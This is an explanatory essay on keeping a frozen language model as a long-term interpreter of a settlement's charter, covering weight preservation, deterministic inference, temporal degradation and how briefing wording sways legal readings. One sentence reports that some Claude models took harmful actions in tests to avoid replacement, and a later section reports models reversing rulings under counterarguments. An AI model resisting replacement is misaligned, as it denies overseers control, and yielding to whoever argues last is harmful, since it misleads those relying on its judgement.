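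The same weights can give a reading from 1860 or from 1925, depending on how the question is phrased. A settler who copied the charter's solemn style might get an older sense of "person" than one who wrote plainly, and neither would know. Stating the year in the question helps. When the *Chronologic* questions specified a date, the conversational Talkie's answers sounded on average 12.6 years too late, a much smaller error than one would expect from its guesses about the current year. GPT-6 Astra's answers were off by an average of 4.0 years. A founders' model would probably drift less than Talkie, since far more of its text would come from its last few decades.

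Even people of the same period disagree with each other. In *Time Machine Experiments*, researchers had Talkie judge twelve contested practices, such as capital punishment and paid work by married women, 25 times each. Eight of the practices came from old Gallup polls, and Talkie's usual verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. This is weak evidence of fidelity, because coin tosses would match at least five about 36% of the time, and all the polls were taken after Talkie's cutoff. The researchers treat the result as a check on the model's voice rather than on what people believed in 1930. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* likewise argues that such models represent surviving archives, not past populations.

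Talkie's verdicts on euthanasia and on spanking children fell on both sides. This could be noise from a weak model or reflect a real division in what people wrote. If the division was real, a settler who asked only once would mistake one side of an argument for the opinion of the whole period.

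## What stays fixed in a frozen model, and what ages

Freezing a model doesn't fix everything about it. Everyone who uses Talkie uses the same weights, yet its answers may name Hoover as president on one occasion and Buchanan on another. People who call a model frozen may mean that its weights never change, that it always gives the same answer to the same input, or that it fits the world as well as it did when its builders finished it. A settlement can easily keep the weights unchanged. Keeping the answers unchanged takes more care, and depends more on the machine and its manual than on the model. Nothing will keep the model fitted to a changing world, but this harms its handling of the cases people bring to it rather than its interpretation of the founders' words.

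### Keeping the numbers

Weights are digital, so a copy can be exact. But disks decay, and occasionally a stored bit flips. The simplest remedy is to store every bit several times and go by the majority. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip, which happens about three times in a million. With nine copies, it is wrong about once in eight trillion. The chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies, as Forethought explains in *AGI and Lock-in*.

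The chance of an error in any one bit has to be this small because a model contains so many bits. The conversational version of Talkie that Levine and colleagues released takes up 26.6 gigabytes, or about 213 billion bits. At the invented failure rate above, three copies would leave about 640,000 bits wrong, and nine would most likely leave none.

In practice, engineers use error-correcting codes, which need much less space. These add check bits calculated from groups of data bits, which let a later reader work out which bit flipped and flip it back. Under some assumptions, a theorem in information theory shows that for a long enough file, a fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes. The theorem doesn't provide a way to build such a code, but according to Forethought, the best current codes come close to its limit.

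If an error did get through, it would probably be either harmless or obvious. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, in the bfloat16 format. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by less than 1%. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies or divides it by 2 to the power of 128, which could well turn the model's output into gibberish. A change that affects only how the model reads one clause would be more dangerous to a settlement. Random damage is very unlikely to cause such a change, but a person might make one on purpose, and error correction would then preserve the altered file as reliably as it had the original.

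Fires and accidents destroy whole copies at once, so the keepers need several in different places. As an illustration, suppose there are ten copies, each with a 10% chance of being lost in any century, and that each loss is independent of the others. The chance of losing all ten in the same century is 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times, or one in ten billion. Much depends on whether someone replaces the lost copies at the end of each century:

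| Time | Chance of losing every copy, with replacement | Chance without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 centuries | 3 in 10 billion | 2 in a million |
| 10 centuries | 1 in a billion | 1.4 in 100 |

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that copies fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that destroys all the copies together, the chance of total loss is about 1% however many copies there are. Forethought considers independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for something like a meteor strike. It therefore recommends scattering copies until only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. During the voyage, a settlement has to keep all its copies aboard the ship. Less dramatic events can also affect every copy. Drives from the same factory may wear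 out in the same decade, or an archivist who needs space may delete a file that nobody has opened for eighty years.

Extra copies need little storage. The raw version of Talkie takes up 53.1 gigabytes, and ten copies of both versions would need less than 800. Even for a model a hundred times larger, ten copies would need only 80 terabytes, which would fit in a small cabinet of present-day drives.

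### Promises to keep old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. It also reported that some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests to avoid being replaced. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

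A company's lifetime is short compared with a charter's. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) promises that the company will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if it ceases to exist, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. Founders would need to think about both the company closing and a deletion order. A later government that dislikes the model's interpretations of the charter might well pass a law to have the model deleted.

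Keeping a file is also much cheaper than keeping a model in use. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but still lets paying subscribers use it and gives programmers access on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it isn't promising to do the same for every model.

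Users of OpenAI's GPT-4o have asked for something similar. OpenAI withdrew that model from ChatGPT in February 2026 and set October 23 as the end date for programmers' access to its earliest version. In early October, a supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights. The proposal did not ask for the training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The weights alone may satisfy people who miss talking to a model, but settlers would also want the training data and methods.

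Anyone who uses a model through a company's service, rather than from their own copy of the file, can't be sure that the weights are the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may switch to a new version under the same model name without telling users. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if any bit does. The founders could record this number permanently, for example by engraving it on a wall.

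### Getting the same answer twice

A perfectly preserved model can still give different answers to the same question. The weights assign a probability to every possible next token. A separate program then chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats. It usually chooses at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. The program raises each word's probability to the power of 1 ÷ T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives "confined" a probability of 60% and "stored" 40% as the next word after "By pausing her, the operator had her". At a temperature of 1, the program picks "confined" 60% of the time. At 0.5, it squares both probabilities, to 0.36 and 0.16, so the share for "confined" rises to 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or 69%. As the temperature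 approaches zero, that share approaches 100%.

Setting the temperature to zero should therefore make answers repeatable, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give varying answers at that setting. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

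The formats that language models use are nearly as coarse. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which bfloat16 stores as exactly 1. Such rounding usually doesn't matter, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and everything after that word may change too. The study found that the number of requests processed together, the number of chips and the chip version could all significantly change the responses. The problem was especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a tiny difference near the start can grow into a different chain of thought.

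A frozen model's calculations can vary between runs, mainly because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split its sums differently for batches of different sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at the same moment. Engineers used to blame chips that do many additions in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order, but Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' reply that a typical calculation of this kind contains hardly any steps where that could happen. *DiFR* (2025) describes a further cause in models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. These have limited capacity, so other people's tokens can affect which ones process yours.

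Thinking Machines solved this by rewriting the routines so that they add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. With this approach, a model runs somewhat slower. A post on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, mentions a test in which a task took 42 seconds instead of 26. A settlement could avoid the batch problem more simply by having the interpreter handle one question at a time. *DiFR* notes that if the model, software and type of chip all stay the same, anyone can check an answer by running the model again and seeing whether the output is identical.

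Random sampling can be repeatable too. Computers generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that an exact repeat requires fixing both the seed, which controls the sampling, and the order of addition, which affects the rounding.

It is less clear whether repeatable answers are desirable. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against making models deterministic, on the grounds that the variation in their output is valuable. For an interpreter this is partly right. If the founders' writing leaves a model split 51 to 49 on whether the copy was confined, a temperature of zero would produce the same verdict every time, and settlers might think the charter was clear. But they can have both repeatability and variation. The founders could publish a list of a hundred seeds, and the settlers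 could run every question once with each. The hundred answers would show how divided the model was, and anyone could reproduce them. A published list would also stop an official from rerunning the model until it gave the answer he wanted. Without the list, if one run in ten favoured him, he would have a 90% chance of getting that answer within 22 runs.

A model that repeats its answers exactly can still answer a reworded question differently, because a paraphrase is a different input. This is consistent with the behaviour Breen noticed, where a capital letter was enough to produce Victorian verse.

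### A machine to run it, and a manual

After three hundred years, the founders' chips will probably have stopped working, but the settlers need only the chips' arithmetic. If the founders write down every operation, in order, with its rule for rounding, any later computer can reproduce that arithmetic exactly.

Such imitation would be slow, but people deciding a constitutional case could wait the hours or weeks it would take. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 26 billion for a model of Talkie's size. A machine that performed a billion operations per second would need 26 seconds per token, and about five hours for a question and answer totalling 700 tokens. A model a hundred times larger would take three weeks. People could also guard against faults by running each part of the calculation on several machines and using the most common result. This is an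 old method, and Forethought notes that the extra hardware it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

The written description is harder to preserve than the machine. Archivists have a standard that deals with this problem, the Reference Model for an Open Archival Information System, or OAIS. The space agencies' joint committee on data systems drew it up, and it became an international standard in 2003. It separates the stored bits from what it calls representation information, meaning whatever people need in order to turn the bits into something they can understand. For a language model this is a long list:

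- how groups of bits encode numbers
- how those numbers form tables, and which table belongs to which layer
- what calculation each layer performs, and in what order
- which piece of text each token stands for
- how to mark the beginning and end of a question
- how to choose the next token, including the seeds

The program itself can be short. In 2023 the programmer Andrej Karpathy published one that runs models of the Llama 2 design in about 700 lines of C, a common programming language. But anyone reading it needs to know C, and a description of C only helps someone who knows the language it is written in. Under OAIS, each piece of representation information may need more to explain it, until the explanations rely only on what the archive's intended readers already know. The standard therefore requires archives to keep track of what those readers know and to add explanations when that knowledge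 fades.

For the settlers, the regress ends with a manual in the founders' language, which they wanted the interpreter to help them read. The interpreter could explain the manual's obscure words, but only after someone had understood the manual well enough to start the interpreter. The settlers will have to keep the manual readable themselves, perhaps by retranslating it every generation.

Later readers can at least detect errors in a translation of the manual for rebuilding the machine. Suppose the founders store a few hundred questions with the model's answers and the exact probability it gave each token. If a translator later mistakes the word for "row" for the word for "column", the rebuilt machine will produce different probabilities, and someone can look for the error. The charter has no similar check, because choosing a slightly wrong word for "confined" would not change any of these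 numbers.

### How a fixed model falls behind

With enough care, then, a settlement could keep the same weights and get the same answers for centuries, but the model's fit with the world can decline. Researchers call this temporal degradation, and they usually measure it by testing a fixed model on text from after its training.

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) did the best-known early study, *Mind the Gap*. They trained pairs of small models, with 287 million weights each, on equal amounts of text. One model in each pair learned only from text up to September 2017, while the other also learned from text from 2018 and 2019. The researchers tested both on the same 24,000 documents from those two years. They compared the pair month by month because some months have harder documents, which would have looked like ageing if they had tracked only the older model.

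Perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next words, was higher for the outdated model in all three collections:

| Text | Up-to-date model | Outdated model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |

The gap widened each month. Even at its largest it was modest, equivalent to choosing among 21 words instead of 18, but it varied widely. The outdated model fell behind fastest on names and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that became common only after the training text ended, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a poisoning in England in 2018. On these words, the outdated model's perplexity was about 110, compared with 22 for all words. A model with 60% more weights was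 better overall but fell behind just as fast.

Social media text dates quickly too. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 90 million tweets from before 2020, then updated it every three months with 4.2 million new tweets. They tested each version on tweets from every quarter of 2020 and 2021, hiding one token at a time and measuring how well the model guessed it. Scores were typically almost 10% worse after a year. The version from the first quarter of 2020 scored 13.68% worse on tweets from the end of 2021 than on tweets from its own quarter.

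The versions did much better on older tweets than on newer ones, but this was partly because each had been trained on the older tweets as well. A more recent study avoids this problem. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, took three large collections of web text that reach back to 2013 and trained a separate model from scratch on each year of each collection. Every model had 411 million weights and saw about 8.2 billion tokens. They then tested each model on text from every year and calculated its excess loss:

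excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the average surprise, on text from year t, of a model trained on text from year s. Subtracting L(t, t), the same figure for a model trained on text from year t, removes the effect of some years being harder to predict than others. For instance, a model trained on 2014 text and tested on 2022 text is compared with a model trained on 2022 text.

Excess loss rose smoothly as the gap between the model's year and the text's year grew, and it rose faster when the model was older than the text than when it was newer. Thomas and colleagues find this unsurprising, since time runs in one direction. Part of the reason may be that a model's training data could include writing from earlier years but not from later ones. For example, a web page collected in 2022 could date from 2014.

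This asymmetry works against a frozen interpreter, which will always be an old model reading new text. If the settlers gave the charter to a model of their own, that model would have the advantage of reading older text. However, the evidence covers only about a decade, and predicting web pages is very different from interpreting a charter. Some of the change that Thomas and colleagues measured also came from changes in how the pages were collected rather than in how people wrote. In 2017, for example, the project that gathers the pages widened its coverage, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the others.

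Scores on particular tasks change with a text's date less predictably than surprise does. Thomas and colleagues also tested two fixed models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family on dated questions. The models scored lower on more recent passages when identifying the papers cited in a scientific text, but higher on more recent articles when answering questions about the news. All the news articles were from 2020 or earlier, well within the period that the models had read about, so a trend in scores by date can have causes other than a model's age. For the same reason, the rise isn't evidence that the models could handle news from after their training.

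Researchers need period models to study longer gaps. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature, measured how surprising each was to Talkie in bits per byte, and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Events of the early twenty-first century were not much more surprising than those of the 1970s. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in TypewriterLM with their HISTORY-EVENT test.

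Perplexity had to level off eventually. If a model's perplexity rose by 10% a year for three hundred years, it would end up more than two trillion times higher, far worse than if the model picked words at random from a dictionary. Once a name is completely unfamiliar, it can't become any more so, and much of the grammar and everyday vocabulary around it remains familiar. The plateau therefore doesn't mean that Talkie would interpret text from the 2000s as well as text from the 1970s. A sentence about a smartphone app may have the same perplexity as one about a microwave oven, but the app would take much longer to explain than the oven, which could be explained in a sentence.

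### What gets worse, and what doesn't

All of these studies keep the model fixed and test it on text from increasingly distant times, so in the notation of Thomas and colleagues, s stays the same while t moves away from it. In L(s, s), the founders' model on text from the founders' own time, both the model and the text are fixed. If settlers run the preserved model on the charter in three hundred years, they will get exactly the same probabilities as the founders did when they left. If the model associated "confined" with quarantine then, it still will. The research on temporal degradation gives no reason to think that a frozen model gets worse at reading the words of its own era.

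The model's grasp of the cases it has to judge deteriorates. Suppose that in the settlement's speech a "second" has come to mean a person's software copy, and to "shelve" one means to pause it. A clerk writes, "Officer Vane shelved her second at the end of the shift," and asks whether this violated the charter. The model might take a second to be an assistant, or perhaps a formal seconding of a motion, and answer that nobody was confined. It would be using "confined" just as the founders did, but it would have misunderstood what Vane did.

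The clerk's sentence at least looks odd, and the settlers could use this as a warning. Before asking for a reading, they could measure how improbable their description of the case was under the model, in bits per byte, and rewrite any passage with an unusually high figure. This would catch new words more reliably than old words with new meanings. Suppose that by then a "hearing" is an automatic check that takes a fraction of a second and can't order anyone's release. If a clerk truthfully wrote that the copy "was given a hearing before the pause", the sentence would not get a high figure. The founders' model would interpret it to mean that someone had listened to her, and would probably find that the charter had been obeyed.

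The damage will also vary across the charter. Lazaridou and colleagues found that models fell behind faster on politics than on lifestyle, and disputes over a charter tend to concern offices, powers and new ways of using them. A clause about sharing food in a famine might still be easy to apply after three centuries, because reports of famine would still mostly describe hungry people and who had the grain.

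Two of their results suggest that an outdated model can do better when someone gives it the information it lacks. When one of the new words first appeared in an article, the model's perplexity was about 695. On the word's second appearance, perplexity was 76 if the first was still within the stretch of text the model could see, and above 2,700 if it wasn't. The researchers also gave two models 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009, along with the articles. One model was trained up to the end of 2008 and the other up to the end of 2009, and both scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. But these questions only required a model to find the answer in the article and copy it out, which is much easier than deciding whether an old principle covers a new kind of act.

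Models that have aged are usually trained further, but that would defeat the purpose of keeping an interpreter frozen. Lazaridou and colleagues updated their model continually as new documents arrived. This slowed its decline on later text but made it worse at predicting older text.

The founders' tests of the interpreter will age as well. Thomas and colleagues measured how well a model's past scores predict its future ones, using 19 models and 12 sets of dated questions, including one about matching legal citations. The older a score was, the worse it predicted performance on new material, and large errors became especially common. If the founders found that the interpreter agreed with their own people on 95% of test cases, that figure would remain true of those cases but become a steadily worse guide to the cases the settlers bring. Thomas and colleagues propose testing again on recent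 examples, but the settlers can't do this in the same way, because nobody who could say what the founders would have answered will be alive to mark the results.

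## Putting cases from a changed world to an old model

A frozen interpreter's only information about the settlers' world is its briefing, the description of the case that comes with the clause. If the clerk doesn't mention that a hearing now lasts a fraction of a second, the model can't take that into account. The arrangement works only if an old model can learn from a few pages about something its own era never had, and if its answer depends on the facts rather than on how the clerk phrases them. There is little evidence on whether models can learn this way, and most of it comes from weak models. Much of the extensive evidence on how phrasing affects answers is discouraging, although newer models do better than older ones.

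### Explaining a new thing to an old model

The clerk could write the briefing in the founders' vocabulary. He or she would describe a "copy" as a mind taken from a living woman and carried on by a calculating machine, and "pausing" her as stopping the machine, so that she neither thinks nor feels until someone starts it again.

Tests by Luo and colleagues suggest that this would help. They took HellaSwag, the test of choosing the right continuation of an everyday scene, and used keywords to remove questions that depended on knowledge from after 1800. This left 5,362 of the 10,042 questions, on subjects such as cooking, fishing and family life. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce 2,048 questions in old-fashioned prose, in which "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". These are the percentages of correct answers:

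| Model | Original questions | Later subjects removed | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie-1930 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing the later subjects made little difference. Rewriting the prose raised the scores of the two weaker period models by about four points and lowered those of the modern models by seven and twelve. Talkie's gain from the rewriting was small enough to be chance. The rewriting may have made some questions easier or harder, but that would tend to move all the scores in the same direction, and they moved in opposite directions. Unfamiliar wording evidently lowers a model's score even when the subject is an old one, such as cooking.

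But these cases were easy to translate, because the researchers had already removed the questions about things a period model couldn't know. Replacing "cookies" with "biscuits" loses little meaning. The old vocabulary has no word for a paused copy, so the clerk has to use the word for the nearest familiar thing, and the clause may already give a clear answer about that thing.

Alternatively, the clerk could keep the new word and show the model how people use it. A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Levine and colleagues tested the limits of this ability by trying to teach period models Python, a programming language that first appeared in 1991. They showed each model some randomly chosen Python functions, then a problem from HumanEval, a standard programming test, and counted the problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts.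 They gave the same test to modern models of the same design, whose training text from the web included code.

The period models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In one problem, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie repeated the original with a minus sign in place of a plus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverses.

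That is impressive for a model whose training text stops before the digital computer, but it is far from understanding a copied mind. With a stronger interpreter, the settlers could teach the word "copy" through a dozen short accounts from ordinary life, such as one copy disputing a debt with her original, or another coming out of storage to find her children grown up. They would have to leave out any court rulings, because the model would learn those from the examples along with the word.

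The settlers might even teach the interpreter their whole language. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) describes experiments in which a model receives a dictionary and a complete grammar book for a language with very little written text, then translates from that language. The English translations from Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang were almost usable. Other researchers have since questioned whether the models understand a grammar book's explanations. If the models rely mainly on its sample sentences, the settlers should send plenty of those and worry less about the rules.

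The charter, the case and three centuries of explanation all have to fit into what the model can take in at once. For TypewriterLM, that is 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. Current models can take in far more, so founders would be limited less by space than by what the clerk thinks to include.

The settlers could reduce that problem by having the model generate questions before it answers, such as whether she agreed to it and who can restart the machine. The clerk would then have less control over which facts the model receives. The questions would also be evidence of what people of the founders' era thought relevant to confinement. But they would be limited to possibilities the model can generate, and might never include whether a second copy of the same woman is still at work down the corridor, which some settlers would consider decisive.

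Further training would give the model the deepest knowledge of the new world, but the model would no longer be frozen. The same weights hold what it knows and how it uses the word "confined", so updating its knowledge might also change how it uses the word. Forethought similarly points out that an AI system's goals depend on its other concepts, and that it is unclear what happens to the goals if those concepts shift in meaning. A briefing leaves the weights unchanged. Settlers who wanted both deep knowledge and a frozen model could train a duplicate on recent text and use it to help write briefings for the original, as long as they didn't mistake the duplicate's readings for the original's.

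### One pause, three true descriptions

In this thought experiment, a copy has worked for eleven years as a water engineer. An officer who needs her computer for something else pauses her without asking, and the computer stores her state. She feels nothing. Only the officer can resume her, and he has set no date. Three clerks each write a briefing for the interpreter, which reads each one with no memory of the others. The interpreter's answers are guesses about how a capable model of the founders' era might respond.

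The first clerk describes a patient: "A woman whose mind is carried on by a machine is in a sleep without dreams. She is in no pain, and she will wake just as she was." The founders' writing often mentions hospitals and anaesthetics, and the model answers that people would not ordinarily call a sleeping patient confined.

The second clerk describes a file: "An officer stopped a program on a computer needed for other work. The computer saved the program's state, and he can start it again from the same point." The model answers that no person is involved, so the clause doesn't apply.

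The third briefing portrays her as a prisoner: "An officer is keeping an engineer from her work and from everyone she knows. She did not agree to this and cannot end it. He has set no date for her return, and nobody has heard her side." The model's answer is that the founders wrote the clause to prevent exactly this.

Everything the clerks have written is true, but each has left out a fact that would weaken the effect: that nobody asked her, that the program has a mind, that she is unaware of the whole thing. The settlers should insist on a briefing that includes every fact, but even that briefing has to call the copy something. "Woman" and "engineer" imply that she is a person and "program" implies that she is a thing, and whether she is a person is half of what the settlers want to know. A cautious clerk might write "the entity", but in the founders' fiction that would often have meant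 a ghost or an alien.

A good interpreter would resist this to some extent. Founders of this century would have argued about whether machines can think, so their model might respond to the second briefing with a question about whether the program does. The choice of words also matters much less when the text is clear. A clerk could describe the settler locked in the storeroom as "lodged" or "kept safe" there, but if the briefing mentions the lock and that he wants to leave, the model should still identify this as confinement.

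For the paused copy, though, the clerk has done much of the interpreting before the model starts. Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, propose a "law of conservation of judgment": lawyers can move value judgements from one stage of constitutional interpretation to another, or from one person to another, but they cannot eliminate them. Settlers who consult a model to avoid deciding whether copies are persons may find that the clerk has already decided it by describing the copy as a "program".

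### How much the wording matters

Researchers have measured a narrower effect, in which the facts stay the same and only the wording of the question changes. When Judge Newsom consulted chatbots about "landscaping" and "physically restrained", he asked one short question about each. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of varying the question, using 138 scenarios about insurance claims, each with the policy's wording and a loss it might or might not cover. An earlier study had put the same scenarios to 1,338 American speakers of English.

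The researchers asked 15 models about each scenario in nine ways. They asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no", and then "no or yes". They also asked whether he was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed that he was, or that he wasn't, and which of two options was right, in both orders. The models were GPT-4, the much older GPT-2, and 13 others from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma families, with up to 70 billion weights. In only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario did the model give the same judgement for all nine phrasings.

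That figure makes the models look worse than they are. Some of the phrasings would confuse anyone, such as asking whether you disagree that John is not covered. Several of the models were raw predictors with no training in answering questions, and three gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plainest version. But leaving out the four most troublesome phrasings raised the share of unanimous results to only 33%. GPT-4, easily the most capable of the group, gave the same judgement for at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 scenarios. It gave the same judgement for all nine in only five scenarios, so in nearly every case someone who wanted the other answer could have found a phrasing that produced it.

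The comparison with people was also mixed. With the best prompt phrasing, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the human majority 83% of the time, against 61% for always answering "covered". In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 gave "yes" a high probability. The 83% also depended on using the human answers to set the probability above which GPT-4's answer counted as "yes". For a frozen interpreter, the founders would have to set that threshold themselves.

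Jonathan Choi tested fewer cases with many more wordings, using Claude 3.5 to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. The models tested included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leading models of 2025. Choi found that their judgements were highly sensitive to the phrasing. Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so they may have changed the case slightly too. Choi's test is the more realistic one for a settlement, since no two clerks would describe a case in exactly the same way.

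Models that reason before answering are more consistent. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) collected new human answers to similar insurance scenarios and found that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in phrasing, although its judgements still differed from people's. Schneider and Anastasopoulos likewise summarize their group's results as showing that the best models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones but can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question.

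Some researchers think the remaining sensitivity is manageable. When McAdams and Engel compared ways of asking GPT about the word "vehicle", the best one asked for a belief and took the answer on a graded scale. Kruse (2026) goes further and locks the prompt so nobody can reword it. Kruse had GPT-4o imitate the 2,835 participants in a survey about the same word, and the distribution of its answers did not differ significantly from theirs. That survey appeared in 2020, so GPT-4o could have learned its results in training, a risk Kruse discusses. Founders could lock the question in the same way by fixing its wording in the charter. But the three clerks differed in how they described the case, and founders can't write that description in advance for a case they have never imagined.

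The most encouraging recent result comes from *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026). The researchers hid a negotiated term in a real contract, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice as often as chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. Language models were right 88% of the time, and their answers stayed consistent across different models and prompts. When the researchers rewrote other terms in ways that shifted the bargaining power, the predictions changed accordingly. A good interpreter should likewise ignore how a question is phrased and respond to the substance. Founders could run the same test on their own documents by hiding a rule and checking whether the interpreter can recover it.

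A model that gives the same answer when a question is reworded may still change it in response to argument. Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both leading models in 2024, whether to uphold abortion rights and whether universities may consider race in admissions. When the researchers specified no method, both models followed the precedents that the Supreme Court had recently overturned. They did the same when told to decide as liberal judges who treat the Constitution as a living document. When told to apply originalism, both voted to overrule those precedents.

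That last change is fine, because a different standard can properly lead to a different result. It is worse that both models reversed themselves every time the researchers replied to a decision with standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could have made, because a frozen interpreter that did this would rule for whichever side spoke last.

Reasoning may not solve this problem. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) compared how well models kept to what they knew about the law when given misleading text. On one index of this, Llama 3.1, an ordinary chat model, scored 78.2%, while GPT-OSS 120B, a larger reasoning model, scored only 43.1%. The paper suggests this is because models trained to reason at length become better at rationalising whatever they read instead of questioning it. GPT-OSS is much weaker than the best current models, so the gap may not apply to them.

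A frozen interpreter would have to believe its briefing about the settlers' world, because it has no other source. But it would have to resist what the briefing says about the meaning of the founders' words, because it is supposed to be the authority on that. A single sentence can concern both: "Our courts have long held that a stored program is not a person" may be a true report about the settlers' courts, but it is also an argument about what the charter means.

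### Consulting several fresh copies

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, the nearest published version of the proposal, concedes that a complex situation can be summarised in many ways and that different summaries could lead to different judgements. For an important decision, it proposes starting many copies of the stored mind and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies could advise on how to inform the others, and all of them could then compare their views or vote.

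In the case of the water engineer, the settlers might give each of the three briefings to three different copies of the model. They could also show all three briefings to a tenth copy and ask what was missing and which words a founder would have found slanted. Its answer might list both "program" and "woman", and mention that the first briefing did not say whether she had agreed. The clerks would then rewrite the briefings and give them to new copies. Since each copy starts from the stored file, no one could gradually sway the interpreter by repeating an argument for years.

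Voting deals well with random mistakes. If each copy has a 30% chance of misreading a clause, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of eleven copies would be wrong about 8% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 13 times in a million.

But copies of one model are not independent. With the same briefing and random seed, they will produce the same answer word for word. They differ only because someone gave them different seeds or briefings, so the result depends on which briefings people wrote. In the example, the patient and file briefings would produce six votes that the officer had respected the charter, and the prisoner briefing would produce three that he hadn't. If a sympathetic clerk gave four more copies new versions of the prisoner briefing, the copies would find against the officer by seven to six, although nothing about the case had changed.

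The level of agreement among the copies is therefore more informative than which side wins. If every copy finds a breach in the storeroom case, however the clerks describe it, the charter probably settles that case, whereas if the answers about the paused engineer change with every briefing, the charter probably leaves that question open. Comparing the answers would help with the fifth premise of the argument, that the interpreter should respect what the charter leaves open, and would give the settlers a reason to commission briefings from people who disagree.

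Some evidence from medicine supports this. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) describes a panel of 34 models that answered 169 radiology questions. When the most popular answer was right, typically 88% of the models had chosen it, compared with 56% when it was wrong. But the models sometimes agreed strongly on a wrong answer, and the panel was made up of different models rather than copies of one.

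Forethought has another check, for copies that have learned a lot about the new world. Someone gives a fresh copy a short, faithful summary of a well-informed copy's decision and asks whether the decision breaks a rule the original never wanted broken. If a copy learned about the settlement over a long conversation and concluded that officers may pause anyone they like, a fresh copy would probably object, and the settlers would know that something had gone wrong.

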